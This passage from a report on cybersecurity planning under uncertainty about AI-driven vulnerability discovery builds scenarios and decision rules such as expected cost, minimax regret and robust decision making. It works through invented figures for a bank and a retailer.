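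The history of fuzzing is encouraging for projects that can repair what AI finds. But fuzzers improved over decades, which gave defenders time to adapt, and someone paid for the computers that ran them. A fuzzer also usually stops at a crash. A person then has to work out whether the crash is dangerous and write the exploit, work that AI has begun to take over.

SATAN and fuzzing are a biased sample if people remember them mainly because the worst fears about them did not come true. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a working exploit from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many machines did not have it. In May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

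Three cases are too few for a reliable base rate, but the releases that only helped people find weaknesses did not cause the feared disaster, while the one that supplied a working exploit did. AI models now do both, so a planner should not start from the record of scanners and fuzzers alone.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Past alarms about technology often overestimated the harm, but forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a test of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the best model reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%.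 Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

Cybersecurity forecasts have erred in the same direction. Examples include AISI's first estimate of the doubling time, its expectations for Zero Energy and the September projection of the year's CVEs. The exceptions come especially from company leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too soon for most companies.

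A benchmark score depends mainly on the model, while a disaster also requires someone who wants to cause it, a target that has not installed the fix and a failure to stop the attack in time. When experts say that a capability is two years away, their forecasting record is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it will arrive in one. But that record does not justify halving the estimated time until a catastrophe, because the people and organisations involved change more slowly than the models.

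## How to build the scenarios

Forecasts of AI capability have often been too low, and nobody knows how quickly banks and maintainers will adapt. A plan that relies on a single forecast is therefore fragile. Scenarios let a planner test the same plan against several possible futures.

### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and stress tests

A forecast states what someone expects, ideally with a probability, such as a 70% chance of more than 150,000 new CVEs in 2027. A threat model describes who might attack a particular system, what they want and how they could get in. A scenario is a consistent account of one way things could develop, not a claim that they will. A stress test applies severe conditions, often taken from a scenario, to a plan and measures the damage.

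A bank might use all four. It could forecast how many flaws its suppliers will report and draw up a threat model for its payment system. It could then write a scenario in which reports triple while suppliers slow down, and run a stress test to see whether its staff could still install the urgent fixes in time. Dowse, in *Scenario Planning Methodology for Future Conflict*, distinguishes scenario planning from contingency planning because scenarios deal with the combined effect of several changes.

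The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) recommends scenarios for deep uncertainty, which it describes as uncertainty that more data cannot resolve. The dispute over AI-driven discovery is a little different, because an experiment that ran old and new models on the same code with the same budget could settle part of it. But that probably won't happen before organisations have to set their 2027 budgets.

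### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the US research institute RAND, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points (quoted in Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026).

The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, prepared several scenarios for its managers. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a similar disruption.

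This is only one success, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that didn't help them. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used the method, yet Phadnis (2017) reported that evidence of its effect on managers' thinking was "almost nonexistent". An extensive search found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgment, all with students. Two of them tested whether scenarios changed people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

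The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker, who ran one of those two, thinks scenarios may work by using one mental error to correct another. People tend to be too sure of their estimates, so they give ranges that are too narrow. A detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which can widen the range.

A planner therefore can't rely on scenarios to improve anyone's judgment, but can still use them to calculate how the same plan would do under different assumptions.

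### Fix the decision, then list what is agreed

Suppose the board of a mid-sized bank must decide by the end of December 2026 how much to spend on fixing software flaws in 2027. Writing down the decision and its deadline first helps keep out questions that wouldn't affect the budget. The UK scenarios run to 2030 and cover jobs and geopolitics as well as security, so the Government Office for Science asks departments to develop more specific versions for their own areas.

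The next step is to list what both sides of the dispute accept, because it belongs in every scenario. Both agree that publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, that attackers use old flaws as well as new ones, and that open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed models within months.

Wack also looked for "predetermined elements", which are consequences of events that have already happened. Heavy rain in the upper Ganges, for example, means a flood downstream a few days later. For the bank, one such element is the arrival of more patches in 2027. In early November, maintainers had still not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic's programme had reported. Some of those reports are duplicates, but many will lead to patches, and the bank will have to install those that affect its software.

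### Three disputed factors

A factor belongs in the scenarios if informed people disagree about it and the answer would change the decision. Whether Anthropic exaggerated in April does not belong, because the bank would set the same budget either way. Three other factors meet both conditions.

**Capability gain at a fixed budget** is the increase in the number of urgent flaws that AI finds for the same total spending. The gain is "large" if the number at least doubles over the year and "modest" if it grows by less. The calculations below multiply the number by 1.5 for a modest gain and by 3 for a large one.

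**Remediation keeps up** if the bank can install fixes at least as fast as urgent flaws arrive. The bank's own budget affects this, so the scenarios should leave out anything that its new budget would buy. The Government Office for Science likewise leaves new UK government policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. Whether the bank keeps up in a scenario then depends on outside conditions, such as whether suppliers provide reliable automatic updates and whether ordinary tools make testing quicker.

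**Access lag.** The bank could compare no lag between defenders and attackers with a lag of six months, which is close to recent estimates for open-weight models.

### From eight combinations to four

Three factors with two values each give eight combinations. According to Dowse, a useful scenario must be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision, challenging to current beliefs and substantially different from the others.

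Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with a simplified version of Shell's exercise. An oil embargo requires producers to act together, so it can't continue in a scenario where their cartel has split. A scenario's numbers can also be inconsistent. If 60 urgent flaws arrive each week and the bank fixes 40, its repair time can't stay at three weeks.

All eight of the bank's combinations are possible, but some are too similar to be worth separating. If the gain is modest, the attackers' older models are nearly as good as the new ones, so the lag makes little difference. With a large gain, a six-month lag would reduce the bank's expected loss in 2027 by about 25% if defenders keep up and about 15% if they fall behind, under the assumptions below. The lag helps less when defenders fall behind because it covers the first half of the year, when the backlog is smaller. Whether defenders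 keep up matters far more than the lag. With a large gain and no lag, the expected loss is $9.4 million if they keep up and $33.3 million if they fall behind.

The bank can therefore drop access lag as a separate factor and vary it within the four remaining scenarios. An AI company deciding how long to restrict a model would instead build its scenarios around the lag.

The Government Office for Science reduced its combinations differently. For its first scenarios, in 2023, it worked with more than 70 experts and chose five uncertain factors. It checked each outcome against every other, removed the incoherent combinations, and had the experts vote for the five most diverse and informative of the 13 that remained. The 2026 update splits one factor in two but still has five scenarios.

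In *The Future Is Plural*, Hoffman (2018) applied the method to US defence, basing the scenarios on great-power rivalry, the US economy and the strength of alliances. Hoffman kept the best case and three darker futures.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) prefer to keep every combination of factors, so that planners can't quietly leave out the ones they dislike. Their pilot for the research organisation Arcadia Impact used three factors for AI-assisted cyber crises: whether someone intended the outcome, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

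Abdelwahed and colleagues use a program called Polyscene to select scenarios. An analyst describes the actors, their aims, their possible actions and the starting situation. The program then returns one story for each outcome reachable within a limited number of events, without ranking the outcomes by likelihood.

| Scenario set | Yes-or-no factors | Combinations | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|
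| UK government, 2023 | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| Hoffman | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, cyber | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Abdelwahed and colleagues, wars among six countries | 15 | 32,768 | 8 |
| The invented bank | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Keeping every combination makes the selection more open, but not neutral. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the most severe one. Their full collection also covers biological threats, loss of control and concentration of power, and it resembles the UK's "Take-Off" scenario more than the calmer "Slow Burn".

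### The four scenarios in numbers

All the figures for the bank are invented. After its usual sorting, the bank now has 20 urgent flaws to fix each week and can fix 25. Testing and scheduling each fix takes three weeks, so about 60 flaws are open at any time. In the modest-gain scenarios, each open flaw has a 1 in 20,000 chance per week of leading to a costly attack. A large gain doubles that chance, because better models also make exploits easier to develop. The average attack costs $10 million.

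**expected annual loss = average number of open flaws × 52 weeks × weekly chance of attack × $10 million**

Today's figures give $1.6 million a year. The table shows 2027, assuming no access lag and no new spending by the bank.

| Scenario | New flaws per week | Fixes possible per week | Average number open | Repair time in December | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, defenders keeping up | 30 | 40 | 90 | 3 weeks | $2.3 million |
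| Large gain, defenders keeping up | 60 | 80 | 180 | 3 weeks | $9.4 million |
| Modest gain, defenders falling behind | 30 | 25 | 205 | 13 weeks | $5.3 million |
| Large gain, defenders falling behind | 60 | 40 | 640 | 29 weeks | $33.3 million |

If the gain is modest and defenders keep up, the bank has more work but can cope because suppliers provide better updates. An early sign would be the number of open flaws settling at a slightly higher level in the spring.

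If the gain is large and defenders keep up, most of the bank's suppliers fix large numbers of flaws quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. This prevents a backlog, but the expected loss is still six times today's because three times as many flaws are open and each is twice as likely to lead to an attack. Early signs of this scenario would be new models that find far more flaws for the same money while the bank's repair times stay the same.

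With a modest gain and defenders falling behind, the problem grows slowly. Each week, five more flaws arrive than the bank can fix, so 260 are waiting by the end of the year. The loss for 2027 is lower than in the previous scenario, but if nothing changes, it reaches $12.1 million in 2028, while the loss with a large gain and defenders keeping up stays at $9.4 million. A board that looked only one year ahead would rank the two scenarios wrongly. The early sign is that the wait for repairs keeps getting longer even though the number of new reports has levelled off.

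If AI gets much better at finding flaws and defenders fall behind, better tools let the bank fix 60% more flaws than today, but 1,040 remain unfixed at the end of the year. The expected loss is 14 times that of the mildest scenario because the bank has more flaws to fix, they stay open longer, and each is more dangerous. Early signs would include a jump in the number of flaws new models find for the same money and longer delays in repairing them.

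The losses are averages, and the loss in a single year can be very different. If attacks happen independently, the bank has a 79% chance of avoiding a costly one in 2027 in the mildest scenario and a 4% chance in the worst. A year without a costly attack would be strong evidence against the worst scenario, but would help much less in telling the other three apart.

The UK scenarios also separate AI capability from security. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have the lowest score for AI capability, but defences generally keep pace with attacks in "Slow Burn", while attackers are generally ahead in "Open Frontier", where open-weight models have nearly caught up. Even in these two scenarios, AI outperforms human experts in cybersecurity by 2030, so a bank that used "Slow Burn" as its modest-gain case would be assuming more cyber capability than the name suggests.

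### How a set of scenarios can mislead

When a report gives a low, a middle and a high scenario, many readers treat the middle one as the forecast. The bank's set has no middle scenario because its two intermediate ones pose different problems. A hurried reader could also mistake Hoffman's best case for the forecast because of its name, the "Base Scenario".

Vivid detail is harder to guard against. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland were to happen. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the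 conjunction fallacy.

The same problem affects step-by-step stories about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, report that supporters of such stories think the detail forces critics to identify the steps they doubt, while sceptics object that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. A story with five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has a 33% chance of happening in full. The bank can limit the effect by agreeing on its numbers before anyone writes the stories, and by describing every scenario in about the same detail.

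A set of scenarios can also concentrate on one kind of threat. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of emergency capabilities. The first UK set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had titles such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". The office added the more hopeful "Augmented Growth" in 2026 to better balance risks and opportunities.

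The bank's own scenarios are also skewed, because every loss in them begins with a software flaw. Most breaches begin in other ways, so a bank that based its whole security budget on these four scenarios would neglect stolen passwords and deceptive emails.

Scenarios leave out some events. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene by giving it the situation on 1 January 2021 and comparing its stories with the events of the next five years. With a limit of five events, the program found possible wars between five pairs of countries. Three of those pairs did fight, and no war broke out between any of the other pairs in the model. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast because the researchers built the model after the wars had happened.

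The program did worse on shipping through the Suez Canal. It found that container lines might divert their ships but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because that sequence involved more than five events. It also couldn't predict that the shipping company Maersk would move cargo across Panama by rail, because nobody had included rail in the model. A bank that built scenarios in May 2026 would probably have missed the US order in June that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The bank can now add a sudden loss of its AI tools as a shock to all four scenarios.

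Attackers also respond to the plan. Dowse describes a method from Australian defence scientists in which planners start with a strategy and change the scenario until the strategy fails. If the bank plans to patch its internet-facing systems first, for example, its staff could imagine attackers entering through a supplier's connection instead, then look for an inexpensive way to limit the damage.

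### Whether to attach probabilities

The UK scenarios come without probabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues don't assign any to theirs either. They argue that experts disagree too much about AI to rank scenarios reliably by likelihood, and that such rankings have failed before. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country hadn't prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19.

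Sarma and colleagues similarly note that military planners prepare for plausible, serious and demanding events without waiting to agree on the odds. A decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts. The bank, for example, might ask how likely it is to fall behind if its suppliers automate their updates.

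The first reason to assign probabilities to scenarios is cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending, while the costs of preparing too much are spread out and easy to overlook. Hoffman quotes the analyst Mark Fitzsimmons, who complained that US defence planners gave uncertainty so much weight that they avoided hard choices. Hoffman disagrees, pointing out that the 2012 US strategy wrongly assumed a benign Russia and an unassertive China. Relying on one forecast is dangerous, as that example shows, but it doesn't follow that planners should treat every scenario alike.

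Leaving out probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. If the bank added a second version of its worst case and gave every scenario equal attention, it would in effect give that case more weight.

A probability makes sense only for a range of outcomes, since the chance of exactly 60 new flaws a week is tiny. The bank's four scenarios can stand for ranges because the gain either doubles the number of flaws or doesn't, and the bank either keeps up or falls behind. Every possible outcome then belongs to exactly one scenario, and the four probabilities add up to 100%. The UK scenarios can't be assigned probabilities this way because the future may combine parts of several.

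The bank should also avoid estimating the two factors separately and multiplying the results, because a large gain makes falling behind more likely. Suppose it gives a large gain a 50% chance, and thinks it would fall behind 70% of the time after a large gain and 40% of the time after a modest one. The worst scenario, in which the gain is large and the bank falls behind, then has a 35% chance. Multiplying 50% by the overall chance of falling behind, which is 55%, would underestimate it at about 28%.

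Reasonable people could still disagree about the probabilities. If the worst scenario has a 10% chance and the others have 30% each, the bank's expected loss is $8.4 million. If the worst has a 40% chance and the others have 20% each, it is $16.7 million. It is most practical to build the scenarios without probabilities first, then try several sets of probabilities that different directors would defend. If the same plan is best under every set, the directors don't have to agree on the probabilities.

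## How to choose a plan while the facts are disputed

Two directors can disagree about how dangerous AI-driven discovery is and still vote for the same plan. Whether they can agree on a plan depends mainly on what each one would cost in each scenario, which they can estimate before anyone settles the argument about AI.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how the parts of a system affect each other, how probable the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. A car insurer rarely has this problem, because past accidents are a fairly good guide to next year's. The dispute about AI involves disagreement of all three kinds. Researchers disagree about whether people can find all the flaws in a program or whether programmers will keep adding new ones. Sceptics and pessimists would give the worst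 scenario very different probabilities. A hospital and an online shop could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an hour offline is worse than a stolen file.

### Three plans for one company

Suppose a British retailer must choose one of three security plans for the next three years, and uses the same four scenarios as the bank. Under usual patching, it would keep its present staff and schedule. Under faster patching and divided networks, it would hire people to test and install fixes, and put barriers inside its network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Under emergency measures, it would install every urgent fix immediately, day or night, and take exposed services offline until they are fixed.

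The table gives invented total costs in £ million. They include the money spent on the plan, lost business and the expected damage from attacks.

| Plan | Modest gain, keeping up | Large gain, keeping up | Modest gain, falling behind | Large gain, falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patching | 2 | 8 | 15 | 40 |
| Faster patching, divided networks | 5 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Emergency measures | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |

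Emergency measures cost about the same in every scenario because most of the cost is staff and lost sales. They cost slightly less in the worst scenario because competitors are also taking services offline, so fewer customers leave.

### Rules for choosing

The most familiar decision rule is to pick the plan with the lowest **expected cost**. The retailer multiplies a plan's cost in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. If the worst scenario has a 10% chance and the others have 30% each, usual patching has an expected cost of £11.5 million, faster patching £7.2 million and emergency measures £13.2 million. If the worst has a 40% chance and the others 20% each, the figures are £21 million, £9.8 million and £12.8 million. Faster patching is cheapest in both cases, but the directors must supply probabilities to use this rule.

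The board can check for **dominance** without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. One plan dominates another if it costs no more in any scenario and less in at least one. Suppose a salesperson offers the retailer another AI scanner, but nobody has time to fix what it finds. The scanner would add £2 million to the cost of usual patching in every scenario and prevent no attacks. Usual patching therefore dominates this plan, and the board can reject it without discussing how severe the AI threat is. None of the three plans in the table dominates another, which is common once the obviously bad plans are gone.

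A very cautious board might compare only the highest cost of each plan, which is £40 million for usual patching, £15 million for faster patching and £14 million for emergency measures. The board would choose emergency measures to save £1 million in the worst case, even though they cost £9 million more than faster patching in the mildest scenario.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing regrets instead. The regret of a plan in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best plan for that scenario. In the mildest scenario, for example, usual patching is the best plan and costs £2 million. Emergency measures cost £14 million, so their regret is £12 million. Savage's rule, **minimax regret**, is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

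| Plan | Modest gain, keeping up | Large gain, keeping up | Modest gain, falling behind | Large gain, falling behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patching | 0 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| Faster patching, divided networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency measures | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

A retailer that chooses faster patching will never be more than £3 million worse off than if it had known the future. Regret also matters in practice to directors, who may later have to explain to shareholders why they spent too much or too little.

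The last rule is to set a cost limit and look for a plan with **acceptable performance**, meaning that it stays within the limit in every scenario. If the retailer can't survive a cost above £15 million, both faster patching and emergency measures are acceptable. At a limit of £14 million, only emergency measures are. At £10 million, no plan passes in every scenario, though faster patching passes in three, usual patching in two and emergency measures in none. This rule suits a company that could go bankrupt, because a loss that closes the business does harm beyond the money lost. But a small change in the limit can change which plans pass, so the board should take the limit from its accounts before looking at the table.

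### How much of the dispute matters

To see which disagreements affect the choice, suppose that only the mildest and worst scenarios are possible, and call the probability of the worst one *p*. The expected costs in £ million are:

- usual patching: 2 + 38*p*
- faster patching: 5 + 10*p*
- emergency measures: 14 − 2*p*

Usual patching and faster patching cost the same when 28*p* = 3, so *p* is about 11%. Faster patching and emergency measures cost the same when 12*p* = 9, so *p* is 75%. Faster patching is cheapest when *p* is between those values.

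A sceptic who gives the worst scenario a 15% chance and a pessimist who gives it 60% should therefore vote for the same plan. The retailer can set its budget without settling their disagreements about cheap models, Firefox and the fix rate. Only someone almost certain that the danger is small, or very confident that it is large, has a reason to vote differently.

Including the other two scenarios changes the range a little. Faster patching is £9 million cheaper than emergency measures in the mildest scenario, but only £5 million cheaper when the gain is modest and defenders fall behind. If all the remaining probability went to the second of these, emergency measures would become cheaper once the probability of the worst scenario passed 62.5%. Faster patching is therefore cheapest when that probability is between about 11% and 62.5%, however the directors divide the rest.

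### Looking for the way a plan fails

That result depends on the costs in the table, which are also uncertain. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, deals with this by testing a plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the analysis "backward", because planners start with a plan and search for futures in which it would fail, instead of starting with a forecast and working out the best plan for it.

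The method has four steps. First, the decision-makers agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model of the plan many times, with different assumptions each time. Next, they use statistics to find what the failures have in common. Finally, the decision-makers compare ways of preventing those failures and decide which are worth adopting. They usually repeat the steps, because a repaired plan may fail in a new way.

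RAND used RDM to test a Southern California water agency's long-range plan. The 2005 plan called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the agency hadn't considered climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate, which the agency counted as failure.

Costs rose too far only when three of the model's six uncertain factors combined: rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of the rain reached the underground supply, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency's managers and customers could then discuss this specific danger without first agreeing about climate change. They chose a version of the plan with more recycling, more water stored from wet years and regular reviews. That version failed in 25 cases.

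A second example shows how a single forecast can hide the assumption that determines its result. After the attacks of September 2001, US insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress promised that if insurers resumed this coverage, the government would pay part of their losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew that promise. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money.

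RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs. Whether the programme saved money depended most on two of them, the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two government bodies had assumed Congress would pay these owners nothing, but renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the programme, although it might have done so without the analysis. Both of these success stories come from the people who developed the method.

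The retailer can do a small version of the search on a spreadsheet. The most doubtful figure is the £15 million that faster patching costs in the worst scenario. It depends on the barriers inside the network stopping intruders. If the barriers all rely on one product and attackers find a flaw in it, an intruder could cross them all at once. The table shows what happens as that cost rises, again using only the mildest and worst scenarios.

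| Cost of faster patching in the worst scenario | Probability of the worst scenario at which faster patching is cheapest |
|---|---|
| £15 million | 11% to 75% |
| £20 million | 13% to 53% |
| £25 million | 17% to 41% |
| £30 million | 23% to 33% |
| £35 million | None |

At £35 million, faster patching is never the cheapest plan, because it beats usual patching only if the worst scenario's probability, *p*, is above 37.5%, and beats emergency measures only if *p* is below about 28%. The choice is now between usual patching and emergency measures, which cost the same when 2 + 38*p* = 14 − 2*p*, or at a probability of 30%. A sceptic at 15% would choose usual patching and a pessimist at 60% would choose emergency measures, so the dispute about AI would matter a great deal.

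Faster patching is cheapest at some probabilities only if a bad year would cost less than £33 million. The directors may find it easier to judge whether the cost would exceed that amount than to judge how fast AI will improve.

### What further evidence is worth

Evidence is worth buying only if some possible result would change the plan. Its value is the expected saving from choosing a better plan, and the retailer should compare that with the cost of buying the evidence and waiting for it.

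Suppose a study could identify which of the two scenarios the retailer is in, and would be right 75% of the time in either one. The retailer initially gives the worst scenario a 30% probability. By Bayes' rule, an alarming result raises this to 56%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 12.5%.

| | Faster patching costs £15 million in the worst scenario | Faster patching costs £35 million in the worst scenario |
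|---|---|---|
| Best plan without the study | Faster patching | Usual patching or emergency measures (equal) |
| Expected cost without the study | £8 million | £13.4 million |
| Best plan after a reassuring result | Faster patching | Usual patching |
| Best plan after an alarming result | Faster patching | Emergency measures |
| Expected cost with the study | £8 million | £9.2 million |
| **Value of the study** | **Nothing** | **£4.2 million** |

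The study is equally accurate in both columns. In the left-hand one it is worthless because 12.5% and 56% both fall between 11% and 75%, the range in which the retailer would choose faster patching anyway. If the study were slightly more accurate, and right 80% of the time, the retailer would switch to usual patching after a reassuring result, but the average saving would be only about £180,000. Perfect knowledge of the future would save £3 million in the left-hand column and £8.4 million in the right-hand one.

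The £4.2 million is the most the retailer should give up for the study, including any losses while it waits for the result. Waiting is expensive in this field, and the result may also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month study could describe a model that attackers no longer use.

Testing the retailer's own network may be a better purchase. Suppose the directors think that £15 million and £35 million are equally likely, and hire security testers who can find out for certain whether the barriers hold. Without the test, if the worst scenario has a 50% chance, the retailer would choose emergency measures at an expected cost of £13 million. If the testers found that the barriers hold, it could switch to faster patching at £10 million, so the test is worth £1.5 million on average. If the chance of the worst scenario is 30%, the test is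 worth about £300,000. These figures exclude the benefit of repairing any weak barrier the testers find. A company can commission such a test whenever it likes, but it can't make AI laboratories publish the comparison that would settle the argument about capability.

Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasts are useful to someone who has already decided to plan for many futures, partly because they help separate investments that are useful in every scenario from those that depend on one assumption. For governments, the researchers put technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems in the first group. The retailer's equivalent might be an accurate list of the software it runs, since it can't patch a program it doesn't know it has.

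### A trial with government capabilities

A board whose members prefer different decision rules can choose a plan more easily if most of the rules lead to the same one. Mengesha and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in their Arcadia Impact pilot on what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. They defined each capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in public use. For each scenario, they judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and how much harm using it would do.

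They then ranked the capabilities under five rules. The broadest, which they call "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability would help without severe side effects. Despite its name, this rule doesn't use Savage's calculation of regret. Another rule counts only capabilities that harm no third parties, and another counts only those with no substitute.

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. One rule differed because it counted only capabilities strong enough to change the course of the crisis. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely met that standard. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

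If this agreement holds up, a government could start on the highest-ranked capabilities before ministers decide how much risk to accept. The pilot is only weak evidence that it will hold up. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did the rating itself because it had no panel of experts. The researchers say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

The rules also agree partly because they share many conditions. Four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective, and the worst-case rule is the "no substitute" rule applied to the seven most severe scenarios. The ratings rank capabilities but don't show how much to spend on each, so a finance ministry would still need costs. For the retailer, comparing the highest costs favours emergency measures while minimax regret favours faster patching, so planners need to check for each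 decision whether rules agree.

### Who fills in the table

Anyone who writes a table like the retailer's can skew the result. A company that sells emergency support could raise one number from 15 to 35, and the recommended plan would never come out best. It might do this without meaning to mislead anyone, if it believes its own sales material.

Under minimax regret, the result depends on which plans are compared, too. Suppose the board also considers an insurance policy that would cost the retailer £20 million in each of the three milder scenarios but only £1 million in the worst, where it pays out generously. The policy's largest regret is £18 million, so the board would not buy it. But it reduces the lowest possible cost in the worst scenario from £12 million to £1 million. This raises the largest regret of faster patching from £3 million to £14 million, while that of emergency measures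 stays at £12 million. The board would then switch from faster patching to emergency measures because of a policy it doesn't want. When the answer changes like this, the directors should check it against expected cost or a spending limit, since adding an unwanted plan cannot reverse the order of two others under those rules.

A single forecast is just as easy to rig as a table, and the terrorism insurance case shows that its critical assumption can be harder to find. With a table, opponents can point to the number they dispute. The board can make this easier by agreeing on the costs before it picks a rule, asking a sceptic and a pessimist to fill in separate copies, and publishing the turning points. If the sceptic says £12 million and the pessimist says £28 million, both are below the £33 million turning point, so they can move on to comparing probabilities. If a supplier provides the entries,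 the board should also ask what that supplier sells.

### When one extreme scenario decides everything

Rules based on the largest cost or regret give a very unlikely disaster as much influence as a likely one. Suppose a director adds a catastrophe in which usual patching costs the retailer £500 million, faster patching £400 million and emergency measures £150 million. Faster patching now has a regret of £250 million, and minimax regret favours emergency measures, even if the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A director could therefore get their preferred plan chosen by inventing an extreme enough scenario.

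The directors can calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for emergency measures to have the lower expected cost. If the original four scenarios are equally likely, faster patching has an expected cost of £8.5 million and emergency measures £13 million. Adding the catastrophe makes emergency measures cheaper only if its probability over the three years is above about 1.8%. The directors can decide whether the probability is above or below that figure without agreeing on its exact value.

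Some boards will reasonably want more protection than this calculation suggests, because a £400 million loss could end the company. They can set a limit for ruinous losses, but they also need to say how improbable a scenario must be before they stop planning for it, since no plan can protect against every possible scenario.

### What haste costs

An internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline on 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources. The patches followed an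 urgent alert in October about serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web.

The NSA said only that the trouble arose during "scheduled routine maintenance" and that its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November. In Clayton's account, the patching was a cause of the outage, but that doesn't show that slower patching would have prevented it.

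A planner should not attribute every outage in November to AI-driven discovery. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work caused some limited outages and delays. They also report that Microsoft traced part of its 11 November outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, and said that AI had not caused the outage.

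The retailer's table left out failed updates, so it understated the cost of hurrying. Suppose the retailer installs 3,000 updates over the three years, and each failure costs £200,000. With careful testing, one update in 1,000 fails, which costs £600,000. If hurried staff cut the testing short and one in 200 fails, the cost is £3 million. This adds £2.4 million to the cost of both faster patching and emergency measures. If only the mildest and worst scenarios are considered, faster patching is now cheapest when the worst has a probability between about 19% and 75%. The lower limit was previously 11%, so a sceptic who gives the worst scenario a 15% probability would now be right to vote for usual patching.

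Precaution can also do harm that nobody records. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can hinder defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the innovations that never happened. At the retailer, people who spend their nights installing patches aren't replacing the oldest servers or looking for stolen passwords. These harms belong in the table too, even as rough guesses, because leaving them blank treats them as zero.

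The retailer can reduce the harm from rushed updates by installing each one on a few machines first and on the rest a day later. This catches many of the failures but leaves the remaining machines exposed for one more day. For a flaw in an internal printing system, the extra day is probably worth it. If criminals are already using a flaw against servers open to the internet, the retailer may do better to take its servers offline, or to patch them immediately and accept the risk that they won't restart.

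## Indicators, triggers and the plans made in 2026

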